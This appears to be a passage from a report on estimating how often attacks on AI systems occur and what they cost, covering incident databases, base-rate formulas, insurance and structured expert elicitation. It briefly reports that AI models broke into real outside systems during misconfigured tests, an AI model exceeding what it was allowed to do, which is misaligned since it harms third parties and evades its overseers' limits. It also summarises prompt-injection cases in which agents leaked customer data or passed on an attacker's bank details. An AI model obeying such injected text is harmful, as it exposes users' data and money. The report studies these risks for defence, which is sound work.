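If leaders want a yearly figure, the team has to state the assumed number of attempts in the same sentence, as in "if customers try this ten times a year, we estimate a 5% chance of a loss." The team should also repeat the test whenever the model behind the agent changes. The booking company's page calls for a review before the agent gets any new permission, but a supplier can replace the model without changing permissions.

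## Incident and loss records: how often attacks on AI systems occur and what they cost

Attack tests don't show how many attempts a company should expect in a year. Records of past incidents may help. If the booking company knew how many businesses ran an AI support agent last year, and how many of those lost customer records through it, it could divide the second number by the first to get a base rate. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a comparable group over a stated period. Several organisations keep lists of attacks on AI systems, but they seldom include a count of the systems that attackers could have hit.

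### What the lists contain

ATLAS has the most detailed public case studies, but it is selective. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed a case in 2025, counted only 31 accepted since 2020. The total has roughly doubled since that count. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, and for gaps in its coverage of systems that coordinate AI agents. Relying on documented attacks would help in estimating frequency, but some of the ATLAS cases were not real attacks.

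MITRE also runs a private exchange, AI Incident Sharing, through which trusted contributors have shared anonymised reports of real incidents since September 2024 (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*). Companies may disclose things there that they would never publish. Colter and colleagues want contributors to report the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the attack was detected. These details help defenders recognise the same attack elsewhere, but they don't include the number of similar systems that had no incident.

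The public AI Incident Database is much broader than ATLAS. It collects reports of all kinds of harm from AI, including accidents and deepfake fraud, so its total is not a count of attacks on AI systems. One ATLAS case cites incident number 898 in the database, which suggests the difference in size. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searched the database for attacks missing from ATLAS and lists eight. It classes six as traditional attacks, so a team that looks only for exotic manipulation of models could overlook most of the eight.

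Many annual breach reports study organisations that have already had a breach, so they can show what share of breaches involved AI but not how likely a company that uses AI is to have such a breach. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies have a breach, and 5 of those breaches involve an AI system. AI is then involved in 10% of breaches, but if 500 of the companies use AI, only 1% of those 500 had a breach involving AI.

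### Twelve consecutive ATLAS cases

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file, labels each case study as an "exercise", meaning a demonstration by researchers or a red team, or an "incident". Of the twelve cases numbered CS0025 to CS0036, eight are exercises. Twelve neighbouring entries aren't a random sample, so the share in the whole catalogue could be quite different. The four incidents also vary a great deal:

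| Incident | What happened | Loss to a victim |
|---|---|---|
| LLMjacking (2024) | Criminals used stolen cloud credentials to run language models and offer access to other criminals | Yes, the account holders' computing bills |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face, a public model repository (2025) | Someone uploaded model files that gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded them | MITRE names no victim |
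| Evasion of a phishing detector (2022) | Criminals altered brand logos on fake web pages and fooled one of the detector's models | None described, because other parts of the detector flagged the pages |
| ProKYC (2024) | A criminal group sold a deepfake tool for passing identity checks | MITRE describes how a buyer could use it, not a particular fraud |

Only the first clearly describes criminals taking something of value from a victim. Indirect prompt injection was used in three of the eight exercises, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google Bard and Slack AI, but in none of the four incidents.

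The next case, CS0037, closely resembles the booking company's main risk. Researchers at the security company Zenity built a customer service agent modelled on one that the consultancy McKinsey had made. The agent read customers' emails, looked up their earlier dealings with the firm and wrote to the right consultant. The researchers used prompt injections to find out which tools the agent had, then got it to email them private customer data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, though MITRE notes that other prompts may still work. The case is good evidence that the attack is possible, but not that it is common.

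### Maturity labels as evidence of likelihood

ATLAS's maturity labels come from cases like these, and some of the results are odd. MITRE labels reading a target's technical blogs "feasible", meaning it has worked only in research. Real attackers surely read blogs, but nobody has documented it in a form that ATLAS uses. Downloading public models and data, which ATLAS calls "Acquire Public AI Artifacts", is labeled "realized". A team that turned the labels into likelihoods would rate downloading high and reading blogs low, although both are preparation that harms no one.

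The labels are also insensitive to frequency. Suppose that attackers use a technique $N$ times and that each use has a chance $r$ of becoming a published incident. The chance that at least one does, which earns the technique its "realized" label, is

$$1 - (1 - r)^N$$

If attackers use a conspicuous technique 10 times and each use has a 10% chance of publication, the chance that at least one use is published is 65%. If they use a quiet technique 1,000 times and each use has a 0.1% chance of publication, that chance is 63%. The two techniques are about equally likely to have the label, even though attackers use the quiet one a hundred times as often.

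When a technique's label changes from "demonstrated" to "realized", it means someone had both the means and a reason to use it, and the case study may show whether the victim resembled the company. The team can still use the change as a prompt to review its own rating, without copying the label into the likelihood column.

### Lists of exploited flaws

Security teams have better evidence for ordinary software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Unlike most ratings of AI attacks, an EPSS score covers a set period, so researchers can later check it against what happened.

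But EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation anywhere, not at a particular company. Suppose 100,000 companies run a faulty program and attackers are certain to exploit it at 200 of them this month. A perfect EPSS forecast would be 100%, but the average company's chance of an attack would be 0.2%.

*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) uses CISA's catalogue to help rank 333 ATT&CK techniques. A technique goes in the top tier if at least ten entities in the data use it, if at least six do and defenders have few ways to detect it, or if it is linked to a catalogued flaw that ransomware groups exploit. Counting the entities that use a technique is more informative than a maturity label, though a group that attacks every day counts the same as one that attacked once. The study then applies the techniques to AI systems in hospitals. ATLAS explicitly cross-references only 33 of the techniques,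 so the other matches are the study's own inferences.

CISA's catalogue and EPSS depend on CVE identifiers, the public numbers for known software flaws, and many weaknesses in AI systems never get one. In ATLAS's AIKatz case, researchers took login tokens from the memory of the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, which would let an attacker read a user's conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft replied that the attack didn't cross a security boundary that would justify a CVE. These responses may be reasonable, since the attack already requires access to the user's computer, but without a CVE the attack can't appear in either source.

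A dispute over definitions can have the same effect. Colter and colleagues describe ShadowRay, a series of attacks on software called Ray, which companies use to run AI workloads. Ray didn't check who was submitting jobs. Because people disagreed about whether this was a flaw or a feature, security scans left it out, and attackers exploited it for seven months. The booking company can therefore use CISA's catalogue and EPSS for its web server and database, but the absence of prompt injection from them doesn't indicate how likely it is.

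### From a count to a rate

A team that wants a yearly rate from a list of incidents has to correct for the incidents that never reached the list, then divide by the number of systems. If the list has $k$ incidents for one year, victims notice a share $d$ of all incidents, a share $r$ of those reach the list, and $N$ comparable systems were running that year, then the estimated rate per system is

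$$\lambda = \frac{k}{d \times r \times N}$$

Nobody has counted the AI support agents in use, so incident records alone can't show what share of them are attacked each year. Suppose a database lists 20 thefts of customer data through these agents in a year. If victims notice half of such thefts and one in ten of the noticed thefts becomes public, about 400 occurred. The annual rate is 2% if 20,000 agents are in use, but 0.02% if there are 2 million.

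The shares $d$ and $r$ are also uncertain, even for ordinary attacks. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 industry sources and found that 36% of ATT&CK's techniques and 85% of its sub-techniques didn't appear in any of them. Some of those may be rare, but what gets reported also depends on the type of source. Companies that respond to incidents or manage clients' security reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automated monitoring or public information. A technique can therefore seem to become more common because a better-placed observer has started publishing.

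Prompt injection is probably harder to notice than most attacks. *SoK* (2026), which classifies these attacks, examines thirteen named incidents disclosed from 2024 to 2026 and finds that attackers put much of their ingenuity into delivering the injected text, for instance by hiding it from human readers. Victims may also mistake the attack for another kind of incident. In ATLAS's Copilot exercise, a hidden instruction made the assistant give an employee the attacker's bank details for a payment. A real victim would probably record this as invoice fraud and never examine the assistant.

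Logs from security products can fill part of the gap because they include attacks that failed. Norton's researchers found the altered logos in ATLAS's phishing case by going through the logs of a commercial detector. A vendor that screens prompts for thousands of customers could count attempted injections per customer per month, the figure a FAIR analysis needs most. The team would have to check what the vendor counts as an attempt, since a filter that flags every strange sentence will inflate the total. The vendor's customers may also be more exposed or more careful than other organizations.

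### When nobody knows of an incident

For many AI scenarios the count is zero, which is still useful if the team knows how many systems the count covers. Suppose a trade association asks 20 members about their AI support agents. Each has run one for two years, and none has lost customer records through it, so there are 40 system-years without an incident. If the true chance is $p$ per system per year and the years are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{40}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

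$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7.2\%$$

If the yearly chance of an incident were higher than 7.2%, a record of 40 system-years with no incidents would occur less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of system-years gives a quick approximation of this limit, 7.5%.

| System-years without a known incident | Upper limit if victims notice every incident | Upper limit if victims notice half |
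|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 40 | 7% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

A company with one agent would need 300 years without an incident to bring the upper limit on its annual incident rate down to 1%, so it has to pool its records with other companies. Pooling helps only if the systems are comparable. A company whose agent can send email would learn almost nothing about its risk from forty system-years of records on chatbots without that ability.

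The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose all 20 agents run on the same model with similar settings, so that in any year attackers compromise either all of them or none. The association then has two independent observations instead of 40, and two years without a compromise are consistent with a yearly chance as high as 78%. For real agents, the upper limit is somewhere between 7% and 78%, depending on how much the agents have in common.

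The upper limit isn't a best estimate either. The true chance could be far below 7%, and a team that entered 7% as the likelihood of every attack it had never seen would fill the register with invented risks. For the page, an accurate line would be:

> Twenty similar companies have used agents like ours for two years without a known theft of customer records. That history is too short to rule out a 7% yearly chance of such a theft, or a higher chance if some thefts went unnoticed.

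### How a base rate goes out of date

Even a good base rate describes the past, and the number of reported incidents can change within months. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report personal data breaches within three to five days of discovering them. It received 2,094 reports of unauthorised access from 1 April to 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). There were fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the September figure as 303.

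Suppose a Japanese retailer used fiscal 2025 to estimate its own yearly chance of a breach at 1%. If its share of the national total stays the same, each later period implies a different figure:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day | Retailer's yearly chance if that pace continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 | 1% |
| April to June 2026 | Under 200 a month | Under 7 | Under 2% |
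| September 2026 | 303 | 10 | 3% |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 | 14% |

The retailer's old estimate would be wrong by a factor of 14 if October's pace continued, but October may not represent the coming year. *Double Trouble* points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, each of which may file a report. If a single such attack had caused 500 of the 830 reports, there would have been 331 separate attacks, or about 21 a day, still twice the September rate. Xinhua notes that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications companies, so the true number is probably higher.

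These are mostly attacks on ordinary computer systems rather than AI systems, although *Double Trouble* links many of them to attackers who used AI tools. The booking company should raise its estimate for a break-in through its website, but it has no reason to multiply the risk of prompt injection by 14. AI tools could also make AI agents easier to attack, but we can't tell from the Japanese reports whether that has happened.

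Attacks made with AI also need their own risk measures. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score to an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers used no more techniques than medium-risk actors typically do. The campaign stood out because an AI agent coordinated the stages of the attack. Ranking attackers by the number of ATT&CK techniques they used would have placed these attackers in the middle.

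Official warnings can change within weeks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that AI was helping software companies find far more flaws, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The two statements cover slightly different things, since the first is about exploitation of software flaws and the second is about AI-assisted attacks. Still, a team that wrote "no increase observed" in its risk register on 3 November would have had to change the entry within the month, and the increase had apparently begun two months earlier.

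The NCSC published no figures with its warning, so a team can infer the direction of change from it but not a new rate. The agency describes the new tools as noisy and easy to detect but warns that later ones may be stealthier. If they are, recorded attacks could fall even as actual attacks rise.

A company can guard against stale figures by stating the period each base rate covers and deciding in advance what would trigger a revision. For the Japanese retailer, a sensible trigger might be any month with twice the average number of reports. September would have met that threshold, a few weeks before the worst of the surge.

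### Events that no register listed

Incident records don't help with kinds of events that nobody has thought to count. For example, between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

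The intruder was another company's AI model in the middle of a test, rather than a criminal, a customer or a careless employee, and few of the affected organisations would have had that scenario in their risk registers. An analyst using MATRA would probably have discarded it when choosing threat sources. Anyone who searched for past cases in early summer would have found no public ones. Applying the zero-incident formula to that result would have been a mistake, because nobody had been asking companies whether this had happened to them.

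A risk register can't cover every kind of incident, so at the end of each year the team can count how many of the company's incidents matched no scenario in the register. If three out of ten didn't match, leaders should know that when they read the next summary. Unmatched incidents are also a reason to favour controls that work whoever the intruder is, such as limits on what any one account can reach.

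### What attacks have cost

Most published losses from attacks on AI systems are large, and few are averages. In the LLMjacking case, the security company Sysdig estimated that unauthorised use of a single Claude 2.x model could cost the account holder up to $46,000 a day. That is a worst case, so a month of unnoticed use would cost at most about $1.4 million. Colter and colleagues estimated that the computers and processing time attackers hijacked in ShadowRay cost almost $1 billion. That estimate covers all affected users, so a single company would overstate its own impact by using it.

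Cases like these are more likely to become public because they are expensive, so the average published loss would overstate the loss from a typical attack. A company can often get a better estimate by calculating the most it could lose, which doesn't require data on past incidents. If the booking company caps its spending on AI models at $500 a day and checks the account every week, a thief with its credentials can run up at most $3,500 before somebody notices.

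Impact is usually easier to estimate than likelihood. A company knows how many customer records it holds, what an hour of downtime costs and what penalties its contracts contain. Losses also depend more on what was taken than on how it was taken. If an AI agent leaks 10,000 customer records, the company has to notify the same customers and hire much the same investigators as it would after an ordinary database theft. It can therefore use decades of data on ordinary breaches to estimate the impact of a new attack, but not its likelihood.

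Impact is harder to estimate when a few very large losses make up much of the total. In the Japanese data, 2,094 incidents compromised the records of about 260 million people, counting a person once for each incident that affected them. The average is about 124,000 people per incident. A company that planned for that average would overestimate the usual breach, since 588 of the 830 incidents reported in October affected fewer than 100,000 people. It would also badly underestimate the largest breaches, because six incidents in the whole period, or 0.3%, affected more than 10 million people each and so account for at least 23% of the total.

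Losses are hard to estimate for an agent that can take many kinds of action. The number of records limits the cost of a leak, but an agent that can run commands, change bookings and write to customers could cause losses that nobody listed when rating the impact. Harm to people is also hard to express in money, especially when an AI system gives medical advice. In these cases, the team can describe the worst plausible outcome in words and give a figure only for the part it can calculate, such as refunds.

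### What insurance can add

A company can compare its own estimate of the risk with the one implied by an insurance quote, but the quote shouldn't replace its estimate. If an insurer charges $20,000 a year to cover up to $1 million of losses from the support agent, and expects to pay out 60% of its premiums, the price implies an expected loss of $12,000 a year. That is equivalent to a 1.2% chance each year of losing the full $1 million. But the insurer has as few past cases to work from as everyone else, and it may have raised the price to allow for uncertainty or lowered it to win customers.

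Some policies exclude AI altogether. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries and damage to others' property, while cyber insurance usually covers data theft. A company could still have a loss that neither covers. Even without an explicit exclusion, an insurer could argue that the booking company's scenario involves no unauthorised access, because the attacker steals no password and the agent is authorised to read the database and send email.

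The company can find out before an attack whether its policy covers a scenario by describing the scenario to its broker in one sentence and asking for a written answer. If the policy covers it, the register should show the impact both before and after insurance. Insurance reduces the company's financial loss, but it doesn't make the attack less likely or bring back customers who leave. If the scenario isn't covered, the managing director should know that before choosing to accept the risk.

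## Expert estimates of likelihood for attacks with little history

When incident records can't supply a base rate, a team has to ask people who know the subject. Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain their estimates and combine them. Informal questions can easily produce poor estimates. Suppose the booking company's managing director asks a security consultant in the corridor whether customers will attack the AI agent next year. The consultant says "probably", and somebody enters "likely" in the risk register. Nobody has defined an attack, the consultant hasn't said how sure they are, and the engineer who built the agent might have disagreed.

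### What a community vote measures

Many teams start from an existing specialist ranking, such as the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. For the first edition, in 2023, contributors wrote up 43 candidate threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Prompt injection ranked first in that edition and again in the 2025 edition. OWASP's separate list for agent applications, published in December 2025, also relies on the judgement of volunteer specialists.

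A vote measures how many contributors think a threat deserves attention. One voter may choose a threat because it is common, another because it would be disastrous, and a third because developers neglect it. The result doesn't refer to any particular time period or system.

Votes also ignore how much likelier a voter thinks one threat is than another. Suppose 60 of 100 voters put the yearly chance of threat A at 6% and threat B at 5%, while the other 40 put A at 5% and B at 50%. If everyone votes for the likelier threat, A wins 60 to 40, even though the average estimate is 5.6% for A and 23% for B. The OWASP lists are useful for finding threats a team has overlooked, but a threat's position on them shouldn't go into the likelihood column.

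### The steps of the IDEA protocol

The best-known elicitation procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts separately give estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds until they converge. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a shorter version that doesn't aim for consensus. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

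The organisers first write a question that specifies the place, period and unit, so that it has only one reasonable interpretation. They ask at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, to check the wording. Then they recruit the panel. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, though they cite evidence that groups gain little beyond 6 to 12. Seniority and publications are poor guides to who will estimate well. Past performance on similar questions is the best guide, but organisers rarely have records of it.

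Each expert then answers privately. For a quantity, such as a number of attacks, there are four questions, in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the extremes before their best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. They also choose their own confidence level, which reduced overconfidence in earlier research. For the probability of a single event, the organisers drop the fourth question because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

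After the first round, the experts see one another's answers under code names and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks what could make the true value higher or lower. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and let the experts share evidence. The experts then answer again in private, and the organisers average the second answers.

### Three experts and one number

The figure the booking company most needs is the number of times customers will try to steal records through the support agent. In the earlier simulation, an analyst simply guessed between one and ten a year. The team could instead ask three people:

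> How many emails with instructions meant to make our AI agent reveal other customers' records will arrive at the support address between 1 January and 31 December 2027?

The answers below are invented. Each cell in the second and third columns gives the lowest value, the best guess and the highest value.

| Expert | First round | Second round | Confidence | Second-round range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
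| Engineer who built the agent | 2, 4, 10 | 2, 5, 14 | 60% | 1 to 17 |
| Outside security consultant | 10, 30, 90 | 4, 12, 36 | 80% | 4 to 36 |
| Fraud analyst at a payment company | 0, 2, 8 | 1, 4, 10 | 50% | 0 to 14 |

The discussion shows that the consultant had counted every odd message, including customers' requests for the agent to write a poem. The fraud analyst had counted attackers instead of emails, although one attacker may send several. Once they agree on what to count, the consultant's best guess falls from 30 to 12 and the analyst's rises from 2 to 4.

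The ranges still aren't comparable, because the engineer is 60% confident and the consultant 80%. Hemming and colleagues stretch or shrink each range to a common level. If $B$ is the best guess, $L$ and $U$ the lowest and highest values, $C$ the expert's confidence and $S$ the common level, then

$$\text{lower} = B - (B - L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{upper} = B + (U - B)\frac{S}{C}$$

The engineer's upper limit becomes $5 + 9 \times 80/60 = 17$. The analyst's lower limit would be below zero, so the team sets it to zero. This is a rough adjustment, and experts can change their answers if the new range doesn't match what they believe.

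Averaging the three columns gives a best guess of 7 attempts a year, with a range from about 2 to 22. The average best guess in the first round was 12. If 2% of attempts succeed and a quarter of successes cause a loss, as assumed earlier, 7 attempts a year imply a yearly chance of loss of about 3%. The range from 2 to 22 attempts implies a chance from about 1% to 10%, without counting uncertainty in the success and loss rates.

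In the company's break-even calculation, a $50,000 control paid for itself if customers made more than five attempts a year. The average estimate of 7 is above that threshold, but the engineer's best guess is exactly 5 and the analyst's is 4, so the case for the control depends on the consultant's higher estimate. The managing director would not know this if the team reported only the average. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing the individual second-round estimates next to the combined one.

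Averaging the ends of ranges can also produce a range that no expert believes. If one expert expects 1 to 3 attempts and another expects 20 to 40, the averaged range is about 10 to 22. The alternative is to turn each expert's answers into a distribution and combine the distributions, which keeps both the low and the high estimates. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that large comparisons, including one of 73 elicitation studies, found that combining distributions works better. They still prefer simple averaging because participants understand it and a team can do it by hand.

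### Agreement after discussion

Discussion can bring a panel's estimate much closer to the truth. Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one expert gave 0.50 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that it raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, which was still more than twice the true value of 0.14.

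Experts can converge on different answers depending on whom they talk to. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour pilot of the IDEA protocol in which two groups of cybersecurity specialists estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of an AI model. The organisers told them the chance without AI was 25% and described the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve.

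For the easiest exercise, the first answers ran from 25% to 75%. After discussion they ran from 25.5% to 30%. For a much harder exercise, the discussion drew each group together but pushed the two groups apart:

| | First estimates | Second estimates | Change in the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 52% to 58% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% | 34% to 33% |

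The gap between the averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B replied that those problems are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to handle many connected problems. Anyone who had watched only one group would have seen close agreement and might have trusted it too much, and a company that convenes a single panel has no way to discover such a split. With so few people, chance could explain part of the difference.

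Precise questions were also hard to write in the pilot. Participants asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or only once. Murray and colleagues had to discard the answers of two experts who had misread the question. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

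### SaferAI's nine models of attacks made with AI

The pilot came from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In December 2025 it published a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). This study covers criminals and states that use AI to attack ordinary computer systems, so it has no estimate for prompt injection against a support agent. It is still relevant as one of the first systematic attempts to quantify cyber risks that AI is changing too quickly for the records to reflect.

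Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios with the help of four cybersecurity experts. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. Each model has four factors, which multiply to give the expected damage in a year:

$$R = N \times A \times P \times D$$

$N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a successful attack. To estimate $P$, the researchers divided the attack into ATT&CK tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving through the network. They assumed the attacker must succeed at every tactic in the model, so they multiplied together the chances of succeeding at each tactic, given success at the one before.

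Small changes in the probability of each step compound when a model multiplies them together. If an attack has six steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all six roughly triples, from 1.6% to 4.7%. Small errors in the experts' estimates compound in the same way.

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world where attackers get no real benefit from AI, using past cases, published statistics and an expert's review. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They took the tasks from the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the panel, and nine took part.

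The nine experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. It had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave up to 50 sets of answers per round. The experts answered in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and answered again. For the other scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five invented specialists, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

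A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers. Each run drew every factor from a single expert's ranges, so it never mixed one person's pessimism about attackers with another's optimism about damage. Separate clusters of opinion therefore remain visible in the results.

### What the SaferAI study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. It rose further, often by a lot, with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The largest increase with October 2025 AI was in phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI would help personalise emails and research victims. The main factor behind the increases varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

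The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the expected damage fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones in the no-AI estimate, and this lowered the average even where their best guess didn't fall. For quantities, the study calculates the average as

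$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the limits and $m$ is the most likely value. Suppose the no-AI estimate for the number of attackers has limits of 0 and 130 and a most likely value of 10. The average is about 28. If a simulated expert then answers 12, with limits of 5 and 25, the average is 13. The expert thinks that AI adds attackers, but the model shows the number falling by half. The two exceptions are therefore weak evidence that AI makes any attack less dangerous.

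The human experts disagreed far more about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage) than about the chance that a step would succeed, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. A company that models its own risks should expect the same pattern and spend most of its experts' time estimating how many people will attack.

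Some experts judged their own uncertainty much better than others. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's would normally be expected to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). Scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI figure and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. It is important to check for such slips before averaging, because one slip could decide the result in a panel of three.

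Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative judgements, such as which risks to address first. Even these judgements need care, because the narrow ranges may have reversed the direction of two results. The study's summary lists three tactics where AI helps attackers most, while the main text lists five, so a security team that planned its defences from the summary would miss lateral movement and privilege escalation.

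The figures also cover damage to all victims combined, so the booking company would still have to estimate its own share. That share could fall if attackers moved to richer targets, or rise if the company's defences fell behind.

### Simulated experts

Simulated experts are attractive because real ones are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, ranks human specialists as the most valid source of estimates, suggests skilled forecasters as a partial substitute, and treats simulated experts as a possible supplement or replacement. It recommends putting simulated experts through the same kind of structured process as people.

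In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the probability estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Total risk is the product of four factors, three of which are quantities, so these differences multiply. If the simulated experts estimated each quantity at half the human figure, their total would be an eighth of the human one. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

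Murray and colleagues call the lower estimates "conservative." In risk management, a conservative estimate usually errs on the side of caution, which here would mean a higher one, so a summary for leadership should use the word "lower" instead. The simulated experts' estimates also differed less from one another than the human experts' did and had less uncertainty, especially for very capable AI.

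*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the human panel's task with other language models and found a partial explanation. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI study, so the two studies aren't fully independent. The briefing on ransom payments gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was only about the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After the question was reworded, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The other model's estimates rose to 1.7 times the human figure at the highest level of AI ability, so simulated experts don't always give lower estimates than people.

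Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the model the other agents' results, and asked it to predict the hidden rate. The two leading models they tested were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, and their predictions correlated closely with the true values. This is encouraging, but predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is much easier than predicting what criminals will do. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions were little better than noise.

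The ranges were less reliable than the best guesses. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A team that treated them as 80% ranges would be too confident on most questions.

Five simulated experts also differ from one another much less than five people do. In the first round, changing the profile given to a model changed its estimates by 2.4 percentage points on average, while keeping the profile and changing the model changed them by 4.8. After the experts had seen a summary of one another's answers, changing the profile made a difference of only 0.5 points, while changing the model still made a difference of 4.4. Because different profiles on one model give similar estimates, a team that wants a second opinion should use another company's model.

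The booking company could test its question on simulated experts before asking human ones. If two models interpret "attempt" differently, people may too. It could also use simulated experts to estimate minor factors. It should ask human experts for the number of attacks, where simulated and human estimates differ most.

### How accurate the estimates are

An expert is well calibrated if, for example, about seven out of ten events they give a 70% chance happen. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Hemming and colleagues report that the IDEA protocol performed well in a forecasting tournament on world politics that began in 2011, and that people who had done well on earlier questions were the most valuable on later ones. Estimates of attacks on AI systems have no comparable record.

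As a precaution, SaferAI gave the experts advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises, according to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also tested one expert reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests the reviewer read critically and could spot a bad estimate, but the test involved only one person and can't show whether the nine estimates the reviewer accepted were right. The researchers also say they can't validate the models properly because too little data links real damage to AI.

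*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the research organisation GovAI in July 2026, is a study of programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. Halstead and Righetti surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters about the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled if respondents assumed that AI had made widely available the ability to write exploits that spread through common software without any action by the user.

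It should be clear by January whether such a worm appeared, but that will be little evidence of how accurate the forecasters were. The higher estimate applies only if the ability became widely available, so someone has to establish that first. A single year is also weak evidence about a rare event. If one forecaster had said 5% and another 15%, they would have given a year without such a worm a 95% and an 85% chance, so such a year would favour the first by a factor of only 1.12. It would take ten such years to favour the first by three to one.

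A company can learn faster by asking about events that are more frequent than losses. The booking company's experts estimated attempts, which can arrive in any month. If emails arrive independently and the consultant's figure of 12 a year is right, the chance of seeing none in the first three months of 2027 is

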